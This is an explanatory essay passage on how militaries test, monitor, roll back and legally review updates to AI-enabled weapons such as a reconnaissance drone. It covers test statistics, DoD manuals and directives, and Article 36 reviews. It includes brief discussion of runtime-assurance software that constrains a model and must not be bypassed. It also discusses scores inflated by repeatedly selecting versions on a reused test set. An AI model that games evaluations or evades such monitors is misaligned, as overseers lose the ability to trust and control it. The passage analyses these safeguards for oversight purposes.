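| No snow (460) | 434 (94.3%) | 450 (97.8%) |
| All (500) | 470 (94%) | 480 (96%) |

If testers treat the two overall scores as results from independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

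√(0.94 × 0.06/500 + 0.96 × 0.04/500) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

The 95 per cent margin is about twice that, or 2.7 points, so the two-point improvement could be due to chance. The true change could range from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 4.7.

But both versions labelled the same images, so testers can learn more by counting the images that only one version labelled correctly. The table implies that the new version corrected at least 16 errors and introduced at least six. If those were the only changes, a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 5 per cent of the time, so the evidence of improvement would be borderline. With 30 corrected errors and 20 new ones, the net gain would still be ten images, but a coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 20 per cent of the time. The overall scores would be the same in both cases, so testers need to keep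 the result for every image.

The drop in performance in snow could also be due to chance if testers treat the samples as independent, since the margin of error on 40 images is about 16 points. They should still collect more snow images, because 40 are too few to rule out a serious loss, and missing a quarter of vehicles in winter matters more than a two-point gain in the average. About 100 new images would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of this size, even without matching the results image by image. The images need to be new because testers who examine 20 conditions should expect about one to show a "significant" change by chance.

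Snow makes up 8 per cent of the test set but might make up 80 per cent of scenes in a mountain winter. With the accuracies in the table, switching to version 2 there would reduce overall accuracy from 91 to 80 per cent. Version 2 is more accurate overall only where snow appears in less than about 19 per cent of scenes. The army could install version 2 in the lowlands and keep version 1 in the mountains, if it can manage two versions at once.

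### Regression testing

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Engineers usually add a test each time they correct a fault. The drone's regression tests might include scenes with netted trucks, a flight with a failing camera, and operator commands sent at several moments after take-off to catch timing faults like the one Chambers and colleagues found.

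The Department of Defense wants testers to automate regression tests as far as possible, which makes sense because people soon tire of running the same 2,000 scenes every week. A recognition model will rarely get every scene right, and retraining will slightly change which scenes it gets wrong. Testers therefore have to decide beforehand which failures would block a release. They might accept slightly worse recognition of distant trucks but no decline in the drone's response to an order to return.

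If developers have corrected the simulator since the last release, testers have to rerun the old model in the corrected simulator. Otherwise they can't tell whether a lower score comes from the new model or from the simulator's more realistic nets. Regression tests cover only problems that someone has already thought of, so testers also need new scenes.

### How a test set wears out

Testers keep the independent test set away from developers so that nobody can tune a model to it. If testers use the same 500 images to choose among frequent updates, they gradually lose this protection, even if developers never see the images.

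Suppose the developers submit 20 new versions, all with a true accuracy of 94 per cent. Their scores on 500 images will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. On average, the best of 20 independent scores lies 1.9 standard deviations above the true value, so the best version will score about 96 per cent. The developers release that version and report a two-point improvement, which disappears on new images. Successive versions of a model share many mistakes, so chance would probably add less than two points. But the effect can build up if developers train each new version from the previous best scorer.

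A test set needs replacing sooner when testers give developers detailed feedback. If testers report that version 2 fails on white trucks beside snowy buildings, the developers will add such pictures to the training data. The army wants the fault corrected, but the test images of snow then no longer provide an independent estimate of the system's performance. Testers could give those images to the developers and collect replacements from other missions.

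Testers can also keep the test set useful for longer by telling developers only whether a version passed, and by limiting how many versions they may submit. Eventually they need new images. Replacing all 500 every month would take 6,000 images a year, or about 33 hours of labelling, and twice that if a second person labels them too. This is little work for an army, though finding enough scenes with unusual vehicles could take much longer than labelling them. Because a new set may be easier or harder than the last one, testers should run the old version of the system on it as well as the new version.

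### DoDM 5000.101

The department's manual, which took effect in December 2024, divides the data into four kinds. Testers can access all four, but developers don't get the independent test set.

| Dataset | Purpose | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Train the model | Yes |
| Validation (the tuning set) | Adjust the model during training | Yes |
| Test | Measure what the model can do once training ends | Yes, shared with testers |
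| Independent test | Judge performance in realistic operations | No |

The shared test set lets developers and testers measure a model in the same way. The independent set must have no images in common with the other three sets, represent real operations, and include some unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs. The department also wants it to grow over time, but adding 100 images to a heavily used set of 500 would help only a little, because five-sixths of the images would still be old. In one passage the department tells testers to withhold "the test datasets", but elsewhere it uses that term for the shared sets, so a programme should specify which set it means.

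Each programme chooses its own triggers for renewed testing, and the department does not specify how large a change must be. The programme's test strategy has to list the measures that testers will evaluate again if engineers add a sensor or data feed, or if the threat changes. Test plans also have to state when and how often developers train the model, and how changes in performance relate to earlier tests. For the drone, the triggers might be any retraining, a new camera, the first snow, or a five-point fall in recall in a monthly random sample. A vaguer trigger, such as "a significant change", would let a programme that is running late avoid retesting by judging that a change is not significant.

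Testers must also make it possible to detect drift promptly. Software can detect some drift by comparing new images with the training data. If snow appears in 2 per cent of the training images and 60 per cent of this week's, the unit knows, even before anyone has found a missed truck, that the old test results may not apply. A new type of camouflage might barely change such statistics, so people still have to check a sample of the images.

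The department also calls for ways to govern a system in the field, such as automatic alerts and disengagement, and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. These requirements are sensible, but a programme could formally meet several of them with weak triggers and a test set that has hardly grown.

### What the manual leaves out

DoDM 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because the Department of Defense considered the test procedures for it the most mature. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or other advanced types of AI, but the department committed to updating it as test procedures for those types developed.

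The manual leaves a large gap. It covers the drone's recognition model but not a path-planning policy trained by reinforcement learning, or agents like those that fought in the AlphaDogfight Trials. Other Pentagon rules on realistic testing still apply to the aircraft as a whole.

Two later Department of Defense guidebooks cover developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in February, also left generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in September, covers military systems that use AI and act physically in the world, and it makes no exception for reinforcement learning. Both guidebooks are advisory, and neither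 amended the manual.

The February guidebook explains that old results are hard to carry over because a model may react strongly to small changes in its input and depend on its training data in complicated ways, and because developers normally change its configuration quickly. The department therefore advises teams to test continuously, starting early in development and continuing after fielding, rather than in a series of separate events. It wants testers to use simulation to complement live tests, and to keep a continuous digital record of the tests that validate each simulator. Such a record would help testers tell which simulated results they can still use after an update.

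The September guidebook recommends continuous testing, extensive simulation and further tests after a service has accepted a system. It also recommends runtime assurance, in which separate software monitors a system and intervenes if it is about to break a limit, as the safety software on the X-62A did. This can keep some earlier test results valid after an update. If a small, unchanged program always stops a drone from leaving its flight area, testers don't have to prove again that each new model will stay inside, but they do have to check that the new model can't overload or bypass that program. Such a program can't detect labeling errors, such as a tractor with the wrong label.

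### Releasing, watching and reversing an update

A staged release limits the damage from faults that testing missed. Engineers can first run version 2 on current mission video at the base, without showing its marks to operators. They can then install it on a few drones, and on more if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose an army has 200 drones that each fly twice a day, and version 2 has a fault that causes one crash in every 100 flights. If the army installs it on every drone, it can expect four crashes on the first day. If it starts with ten drones, it can expect one crash in five days, and has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one in that time. Even 100 flights without a crash would still be consistent with a crash rate of up to about 3 per cent, so the next stage might involve 50 drones rather than all of them. The early flights also have to cover the conditions in which the drones will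 be used, because flights in July won't show how version 2 performs in snow.

Monitoring continues after the last stage. On a typical day, operators might reject ten of 100 marks. If they reject 18 of 100 on the day after an update, the increase is worth investigating, because ordinary variation would produce 18 or more rejections on only about one day in 100. Counting rejections does not detect trucks that the system missed.

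Returning to an earlier version, known as rollback, needs preparation. Version 1 may not work with a camera or map format that engineers introduced with version 2, so they have to test version 1 with the new equipment and formats before a rollback is needed. Someone must have the authority to order the change, and each drone needs a stored copy of the old version if its unit may lose contact with the base. The opponent may also have learned to evade the old version. In that case, a safer mode, such as recording video without marking any vehicles, could be better than either version.

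### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and links each of those to evidence. The September guidebook recommends assurance cases. They are particularly useful for updates because they show which conclusions depended on the part that changed.

For version 2, the main claim might be that the drone is acceptably safe for marking vehicles by day over snow-free farmland, with an operator checking every mark.

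| Supporting claim | Evidence from version 1 | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stays in its flight area | 3,000 flights without a breach | Still useful if the software that enforces the boundary is unchanged |
| It rarely labels civilian vehicles as military | Score on the independent test set | Needs a new test |
| Operators catch most wrong labels | Trials at a simulated console | Doubtful, since the new model makes different mistakes |
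| The unit will notice a fall in performance | Tests of the alerts | Needs a check that the thresholds suit version 2 |

If version 2 makes fewer mistakes, operators may check its marks less carefully, and the remaining mistakes may be more convincing. Operators may therefore correct a smaller share of the mistakes, so the army can't assume that the model and its operators together have improved as much as the model alone.

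The main weakness of an assurance case is that the people who write it usually want approval. They may present 3,000 summer flights as general evidence of safety and mention the season only in a footnote. An independent reviewer should ask what would make each claim false. The wording of the main claim also matters. If it covers only farmland without snow, the 40 snow images don't undermine it, but the army then has to keep version 2 out of the snow.

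### The case for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the US administration now calls the Department of Defense, argued for quick updates in an AI strategy dated 9 January. It tells officials to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. It also asks them to gather users' feedback within days and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. The strategy creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Congress requires operational testing by law, but the department itself wrote the detailed rules in DoDM 5000.101, such as the requirement for a separate independent test set, so the board could probably waive many of them.

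The strategy also calls for the department to be using the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. This deadline mainly concerns commercial models, many of them for office work, but another project in the strategy would use AI agents in battle management, including for the steps of an attack. The 30-day deadline is one of the department's tightest, and it applies to generative AI, which the department's 2024 test procedures (DoDM 5000.101) don't cover.

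The strategy includes a dedicated simulation project called Ender's Foundry. According to the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, the project will speed up AI-enabled simulation and the feedback loops that connect simulation with development and operations. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, described it to Congress in May as an advanced simulation environment for improving cooperation between people and machines and developing new tactics. He said that data from live exercises inform it, in partnership with DARPA. These official descriptions are a sentence or less each, and none mentions how the department will check the simulator against reality. That omission may be acceptable if the department uses the simulator only to explore tactics, but the simulator would need accreditation before its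 results could replace live tests.

Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, also said that earlier programmes too often delivered systems that were "obsolete upon arrival". This is a real danger, because a drone that recognises only last year's camouflage may pass every test and still be useless. Stanley blamed programmes that kept soldiers apart from developers, and his remedy was to have engineers work alongside the software's users. His example is a good argument for involving users early, but it doesn't show that testing caused the delay.

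### The case for checking every update

Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, argue that the Pentagon can already field software faster than it can assess it. Every change needs verification, including a check that a correction has not broken something else. They accept the need for rapid updates and mention that the US Navy updated a warship's Aegis combat software at sea in 2024. But they also describe a Navy project in which sending out a capability over the air was quick, while confirming that it worked with other systems at scale was complex and slow.

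Schmidt and his colleagues argue that skipping tests can slow adoption. Soldiers who receive a drone with little evidence that it works may use it timidly or leave it in its box. Late testing also raises costs. More than 1,000 F-35s had already left the factory when the aircraft's simulator became operational, so the faults that testers found were more expensive to correct. Schmidt directed the Pentagon's operational test office when it issued DoDM 5000.101, so he has an interest in defending its work, but he and his colleagues also want to change the existing process. They want evidence from developmental tests to count towards operational testing earlier. They also want more investment in automated testing, which they consider too immature to replace experienced testers.

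The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, similarly recommended in December 2025 that the Pentagon revise its test policies to bring testers in early, test repeatedly, and use digital models and continuing user feedback. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to a letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August, the Pentagon had not yet acted on any of them.

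### Fewer people to oversee the tests

While the Department of Defense was planning faster updates, it cut the office that oversees operational testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended its contractor support. Hegseth said that the office had redundant functions that were not required by law and slowed weapons delivery, and that the changes would save over $300 million a year.

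Sources disagree on the office's earlier size. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a staff of 94, including 82 civilians. The lawmakers' letter quotes GAO's figure of 126 authorised civilian positions, which fits the "nearly 100" lost posts in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The positions listed by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) total only 89 before the cut. They fell to 30 in June 2025 and recovered to 45 by January 2026. Land warfare posts fell from 19 to four and recovered only to five.

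The office also reduced the number of programmes on its oversight list from 265 to 173. There were two or three listed programmes per authorised civilian post before the cut in posts, nearly six just after it and a little under four in January 2026. This ratio is a rough measure of workload, since some posts are managerial, but it agrees with GAO's finding that the changes left staff with more work than they could handle. GAO also found that the changes streamlined some processes but left staff without the expertise to oversee some programmes.

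A contractor managed the office's central store of test data, and when the office lost contractor support, staff had no access to the store for about two months, according to the lawmakers' letter. This matters especially for updates, because without the old results nobody can tell whether a new version performs worse. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that GAO asked whether the office needs its own store. The lawmakers also complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026.

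The armed services' own agencies still plan and run operational tests, but these cuts have left fewer people outside the services who can question a test plan or refuse an exception. GAO warned of a greater risk that troops will receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". This warning is a judgement about risk, not a count of failures, and any failures would also be harder to count with fewer people looking for them.

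### How fast is too fast?

Once developers have trained version 2, the checks on the reconnaissance drone could take about a week. Automated regression tests could run overnight, people could label the disputed images and score the independent set the next day, and ten drones could then fly the new version for five days.

Suppose releasing the update immediately would gain three points of recall for that week if it is sound. If it is bad, it will cost 15 points until someone notices and reverses it, and the week of checks would have caught the problem. If the unit takes two weeks to notice, immediate release is worthwhile only if:

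(1 − p) × 3 > p × 15 × 2

Here p, the chance that the update is bad, must be below about 9 per cent. If the unit can notice a bad update and go back to version 1 within a day, the limit rises to about 58 per cent. An army that wants to update quickly may therefore gain more from good monitoring and a tested rollback than from removing tests. Missed trucks would be hard to notice within a day, because analysts would have to examine a random sample of video every day.

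The calculation treats all mistakes as temporary losses of recall. That is roughly right for an unarmed drone whose operator checks every mark, but much less so for an autonomous weapon, because returning to version 1 the next day would not undo an attack on a civilian vehicle. I think releasing first and checking later is reasonable for the drone's map labels in a fast-changing battle, provided operators know they are using a less tested version. The strategy's general claim that delay is the greater risk is much harder to defend for software that chooses what to attack.

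## Legal review before use and after changes

Before an army uses an autonomous weapon, its government needs to know whether the law allows it. States determine this through legal review, which covers new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Reviewers rely partly on test results, so an update that makes those results outdated can also undermine the legal approval.

The main treaty rule is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A weapon may therefore pass review for some uses and fail for others. For example, a large bomb could be lawful against a warship at sea but unlawful against one soldier in a crowded market.

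Article 36 binds only the states that have joined the protocol. The United States has not, although its weapons reviews predate the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross said in a 2006 guide that the duty arguably applies to every state, because states may not use illegal weapons and must check their weapons to comply. This is a good reason for every state to hold reviews, but it does not show that customary law requires them, and the legal scholar Jevglevskaja concluded in 2018 that customary law did not. Only a handful of states are publicly known to hold reviews.

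The treaty does not prescribe a method. The ICRC recommends a standing procedure that starts during the weapon's design and ends before anyone signs a production or purchase contract. Reviewers should be able to order tests. A buyer must carry out its own review rather than rely on the seller's opinion or another state's. This could be difficult for a country that buys a weapon with a recognition model from Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform, because even the company that trained the model can't watch the footage. The buyer's reviewers would need error rates from their own tests.

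A legal review covers both the weapon and how an army plans to use it. If an army connects a reconnaissance drone to a missile battery that fires at every vehicle the drone marks as military, the combination needs a review.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Reviewers first check whether a specific rule bans the weapon, as with poison and blinding lasers. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, so reviewers have to apply the general rules on attacks. The rule of distinction requires armed forces to attack only military targets, and a weapon fails it if users cannot direct the weapon at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The required precautions include doing everything feasible to verify that a target is not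 civilian.

Commanders normally apply most of these rules themselves for each attack, but an autonomous weapon takes over part of that work when it selects a target. Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, therefore argued in 2018 that reviewers should also ask whether an army using the technology as planned can follow the rules for individual attacks.

Simulation is most useful for testing distinction, the weapon's ability to tell military targets from civilian ones. Suppose simulated flights, checked against live ones, show that the drone marks 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly marks 1 per cent of civilian ones. On a front line with 100 vehicles of each kind, it would mark 90 military vehicles and one civilian one. On a motorway with ten military vehicles and 10,000 civilian ones, it would mark nine military vehicles and 100 civilian ones, so 92 per cent of the missiles would be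 aimed at civilian vehicles. A reviewer could approve the weapon for the front line but forbid its use on the motorway. The ICRC wants armies to write such conditions into their rules of engagement or operating procedures.

Simulation can't determine how many errors the law tolerates. Backstrom and Henderson reported in 2012 that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged human soldiers by a standard of "reasonable belief" about a target, while at least two states required "reasonable certainty". Neither standard translates into a percentage. Some specialists propose that a machine should do at least as well as a trained person. Testers could show both the same images and compare the results, although a person may do better in a quiet simulator than under fire.

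Proportionality is harder still, because a simulator can improve the estimate of harm, but someone still has to judge what the attack is worth and whether that justifies the harm. For example, a simulation might predict that a missile fired at a truck would kill one person in the house next to it. If the truck carries rockets that the enemy will fire at a town within the hour, a commander may reasonably decide to attack. If it is empty and broken down, the same expected death is probably excessive. A reviewer could limit the weapon to places without civilians, where questions of proportionality rarely arise, or require a person to judge proportionality each time.

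Precautions fall between the two. Simulated flights might show that a second look takes 40 seconds and cuts the share of civilian vehicles the drone wrongly marks from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, which would be a strong reason to make the second look compulsory. But whether a unit had 40 seconds to spare in a particular attack depends on the circumstances at the time.

### The argument for reviewing updates

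The argument that an updated weapon needs a new review has three premises:

1. States have a duty to review new weapons.
2. A change that affects whether, or where, an army can use a weapon lawfully makes it new for this purpose.
3. Retraining can cause such a change.

If these claims are true, some retrained weapons need a new review, though not necessarily all. A state cannot tell which ones do without examining them, so it needs to do at least a quick legal check of every retrained version.

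Article 36 can be read to cover a new software version for a weapon already in service. One objection is that the article applies to study, development, acquisition and adoption, which all come before use. But an army adopts version 2 when it decides to install it, even if version 1 has been in service for years. The article's purpose also supports this reading, since a state could otherwise get approval for a harmless first version and then replace its software with something that could never have been approved.

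A retrained drone can count as a "new" weapon even if its camera and its job stay the same. The ICRC's guide covers existing weapons modified in a way that alters their function, as well as weapons that have passed a review and are "subsequently modified". States known to hold reviews generally treat a weapon as new if a modification changes its behaviour in a legally significant way. Neither the guide nor the practice of a few states binds everyone, but no better reading of "new" is available. Read literally, the guide is broader than this argument needs, because it would count any modification to a reviewed weapon, even repainting it, so a threshold based on lawful use is more workable.

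Retraining can alter a weapon's legal position even when its targets stay the same, though some doubt this. Accuracy is part of what a reviewer approves, and the ICRC lists the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism among the facts to consider. When developers retrained the drone on records that counted tractors under tarpaulins as military vehicles, it began to mark nearly all such tractors. Its list of targets had not changed, but if a missile battery had been attached, it would have become unlawful to use the drone near farms at harvest time.

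An autonomous weapon needs legal review after it learns from operational data, even though soldiers learn from every battle and no lawyer reviews them each time they return. Soldiers have legal duties, and they can refuse an unlawful order or stand trial for a crime. Because a model can do neither, the people who release it have to find out beforehand what it will do.

The objection that worries me most is that if version 2 makes fewer mistakes about civilians, every week of review leaves the worse version in use. Reviews should therefore be quick and only as deep as the risk requires, and reviewers could perhaps approve a range of future changes in advance. But the army still has to check version 2, because it has no other way to learn whether the new version makes fewer mistakes.

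### Five changes to the same weapon

Suppose reviewers have approved the drone and battery for daytime attacks on tanks and military trucks over farmland. Their approval assumes that the drone wrongly marks no more than 1 per cent of civilian vehicles.

If developers retrain a model with 5,000 added winter images of tanks and trucks, which it already recognises, a full legal review would usually be excessive. Lawyers can set limits in advance and have testers check that the new version stays within them in each approved condition. If the new version makes no mistakes on 300 independently chosen civilian vehicles, its error rate is probably below 1 per cent, and the reviewers can record the result and keep their approval. If it now mistakes tractors for trucks, they have to review it again. Adding winter images doesn't by itself extend the approval to winter, which would be a new condition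 of use.

Adding a new class of target nearly always needs a review, but how extensive it should be depends more on the target's legal category than on the number of labels added to the software. Suppose the army wants the drone to mark fuel lorries. A lorry supplying an armoured brigade looks the same from the air as one supplying a hospital, so even a model that recognised every fuel lorry could not identify which were lawful targets. A new type of enemy tank raises few legal questions because a tank is a military object wherever it stands, so a short review may be enough.

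The confidence threshold is easy to overlook because changing it involves no retraining. Suppose that at a threshold of 90 per cent the drone marks 70 of every 100 military vehicles and two of every 1,000 civilian ones. A unit lowers the threshold to 70 per cent, and the drone now marks 85 of every 100 military vehicles and 15 of every 1,000 civilian ones. It finds about a fifth more military vehicles but marks more than seven times as many civilian ones, and its error rate for civilian vehicles rises to 1.5 per cent, above the approved 1 per cent. A rule that requires review only after retraining would not cover this change. The reviewers could approve a range of thresholds and have the software reject any setting outside it. A higher threshold isn't always safer, because if the same setting governs how the drone recognises ambulances, raising it will make the drone overlook some of them.

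Correcting the simulator can undermine a weapon's approval, even though the weapon has not changed and the argument from newness does not apply. If the reviewers relied on a simulated error rate of 1 per cent and the corrected simulator gives 4 per cent, they approved the weapon on evidence that now looks wrong. The ICRC's guide calls for a new review when new evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects, even after the state has bought it. A correction to the simulated tractors would therefore matter here, but not one to the simulated battery. Mission data can reopen a review on the same grounds when nobody has changed anything, for example if the drone performs much worse in dust than it did in the tests.

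A drone that learns on board changes during a mission, so nobody can review the new version before it acts. The army could let the drone collect lessons in flight but apply them only after it has landed and testers have checked the result. That would be ordinary retraining, without most of the speed of on-board learning. If the drone applies the lessons immediately, reviewers have to decide beforehand what it may learn.

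### Weapons that learn during use

A legal argument published in 2023 about this last case starts from three difficulties. First, a learning weapon's behaviour changes in response to events that nobody can list in advance. Second, the reviewer has to consider the rules for individual attacks, and the weapon has to keep meeting the required standard as it learns. Third, reviewers may be unable to find out why the software acts as it does, because even its makers often can't explain individual decisions.

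On a plain reading of Article 36, reviewers would have to foresee everything the weapon might learn and approve all of it before the first mission. According to the 2023 argument, this is probably impossible except for weapons whose learning is very tightly limited. Many specialists have therefore proposed repeated reviews in the field. Vestner and Rossi, for instance, wrote in 2021 that support was growing for certifying a learning system for a limited set of situations, then monitoring it continuously and correcting it where necessary.

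Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, but if reviewers examine a weapon in the field once a week, it may have spent the days between reviews doing things that nobody had approved. Under the 2023 argument, field reviews are therefore acceptable only if each one covers both what the weapon does now and whatever it could reasonably learn before the next review. If the reviewers can't be sure enough that the weapon will stay within those bounds, they have to restrict its learning or review it again sooner.

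On this argument, how much a weapon may learn depends on the legal risk. Optimisation, in which a weapon gets better at a fixed task, needs no new review as long as it doesn't make unlawful behaviour more likely. For example, a weapon might learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle and still be doing the job that the reviewers approved. But it must not learn to attack closer to civilians than they assumed, even if this would destroy more targets. A human has to review the weapon again once learning changes the kind of risk to civilians or increases it. Similarly, Boothby would accept a system that learns to recognise civilians more reliably, but not one that can loosen limits based on the law.

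I find the condition convincing as law but very hard to meet in practice. Suppose a review finds that the drone wrongly marks 0.5 per cent of civilian vehicles, and the approval allows 1 per cent. If engineers could guarantee that on-board learning would never raise the rate by more than 0.1 percentage points a day, the next review would be due within five days. But it is hard to see how anyone could guarantee that for a neural network when learning can change all its weights. The guarantee would be more plausible if engineers let the network adjust only a few settings, each within a tested range, but this would make the learning less useful.

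Some limits are also easier to enforce than others. The separate software that keeps the drone in its flight area needs only the drone's position, so it works whatever the model learns. A rule to stay 200 metres from civilians works only if the drone can recognise civilians, and a mistake in what the model learns could damage that ability.

The number of drones is another obstacle. If 200 drones each learn different things, and reviewing one takes half a working day, a single round takes 100 working days. Boulanin and Verbruggen, writing in 2017 for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, described research into systems that would report their own changes to show users when a new review might be needed. This would help reviewers choose which drones to examine first. But it is much easier for a drone to report that its weights have changed than to determine whether the change matters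 legally, and a drone that mistakes tractors for trucks has no way to detect the error and report it.

### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's main rules on the subject are in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive requires a legal review. For many autonomous weapons, it also requires three senior officials to approve the weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

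Weapons exempt from this senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles.

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved and the differences put it outside the scope of that approval. Adding fuel lorries as targets would probably meet this test. Lowering a confidence threshold might count as a change to the algorithms, but a programme under time pressure could argue that changing a number leaves the algorithm the same. The directive gives no figure for "substantially". The rule is hard to apply to on-board learning, because the three senior officials cannot review changes made during a flight. They would have to approve the limits of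 the learning in advance, much as in the 2023 argument.

The requirement for legal review is broader than the one for senior review. The military services must ensure that lawyers review the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the requirement does not specify a minimum size for modifications. An update could therefore need legal review even when it is too small to require senior review.

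The services must test a weapon against opponents who adapt, and test any changes made after initial operational testing. They must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or operating environment that call for more tests. If an opponent starts using a new kind of camouflage against an unmodified weapon, this may not trigger a senior review, but it should prompt the services to ask whether the old tests are still good enough.

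This works only if someone monitors the system in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports on a GAO survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, not all of them weapons. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty, and ten answers can't represent more than 300 projects. But monitoring is easier to plan early, while engineers can still decide what the system will record.

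Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed a serious effort to guide development and testing but called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. The directive sets out a process for approving weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then responsible for the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. He added that it does not cover science and technology research. The senior review therefore starts later than the ICRC would like a legal review to start, since Article 36 also applies to the study of a new weapon.

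The directive's 2023 wording may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026, the president ordered the department to update it within 90 days, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, so the deadline was 3 September. Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the new version must account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities and ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

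Congress has considered turning parts of the directive into law, which a defence secretary could not rewrite alone. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the existing review process into law and specify testing criteria. Weapons would also have to record the data and logic they used to select targets, which would help a reviewer find out whether an update had changed their behaviour. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more freedom, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would survive. A narrower provision, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (U.S. Congress), is already law. It covers notification when officials waive the directive's requirements, and adds legal reviews to an earlier provision on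 the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The department has set a deadline for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 under which these reviews should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The department has since issued a corrected copy, according to Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, so the details may differ.

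Ten days seems reasonable for a small update with a complete set of test results, and the condition about new risk resembles the threshold that the argument for new reviews depends on. But whoever decides that a change is immaterial also rules out any further review of it. Officials who reject a request have to sign an explanation, which gives them a reason to approve doubtful cases. A signed explanation of why an update did not need a new review would be just as useful.

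### National reviews or a treaty

Under Article 36, each state reviews its own weapons and sets its own standard. A state does not have to publish its findings, though the ICRC says that states have to share their review procedures with other parties to the protocol. There is a practical reason for secrecy, since an opponent could use a public report on the drone's errors to learn how to hide from it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a state reviewed an update properly, or at all.

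The United States has favoured improving national reviews. In 2015 it proposed that states at the UN talks write a document setting out what a comprehensive review of an autonomous weapon involves. Australia and Israel have described their review processes to other states, and Britain has convened a forum for reviewers. Argentina suggested that such exchanges could lead to common standards. SIPRI researcher Boulanin also argued in 2015 that states could help develop common guidance and strengthen confidence in Article 36 by sharing their procedures. He and his colleague Verbruggen later called Article 36 the only binding mechanism that makes states assess weapons based on new technologies.

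Article 36, a British organisation named after the provision, has put more weight on human control. A reviewer can approve a weapon without guaranteeing such control. The ICRC supports reviews but also wants binding international rules, because it is hard to predict what autonomous weapons will hit, which makes civilians harder to protect. I think the ICRC is right that reviews and binding rules are compatible. A treaty could ban certain weapons for all states, but someone would still have to check whether a new version of a recognition model had turned a permitted weapon into a forbidden one.

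The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its parties endorsed guiding principles that restated the duty of legal review and called for risk assessment during design, development, testing and deployment. These principles are not binding and do not specify when a retrained weapon needs a new review.

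A group of government experts met twice in 2026. news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht* reports that in September 128 states reached consensus on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a point on which they had long disagreed. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the experts' final report sets out "elements for an instrument" that could serve as a basis for negotiations. The press accounts focus on the definition and the dispute over binding rules, and mention no agreed provisions on testing, training data or self-learning. The text was not public at first, so it may contain such provisions that the press did not report.

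The treaty's review conference considered the experts' work in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. More than 100 states wanted a new treaty, and Ukraine was among those that supported or would have accepted one, according to LB.ua. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and because the parties decide by consensus, a few objections were enough to block a mandate to negotiate such rules.

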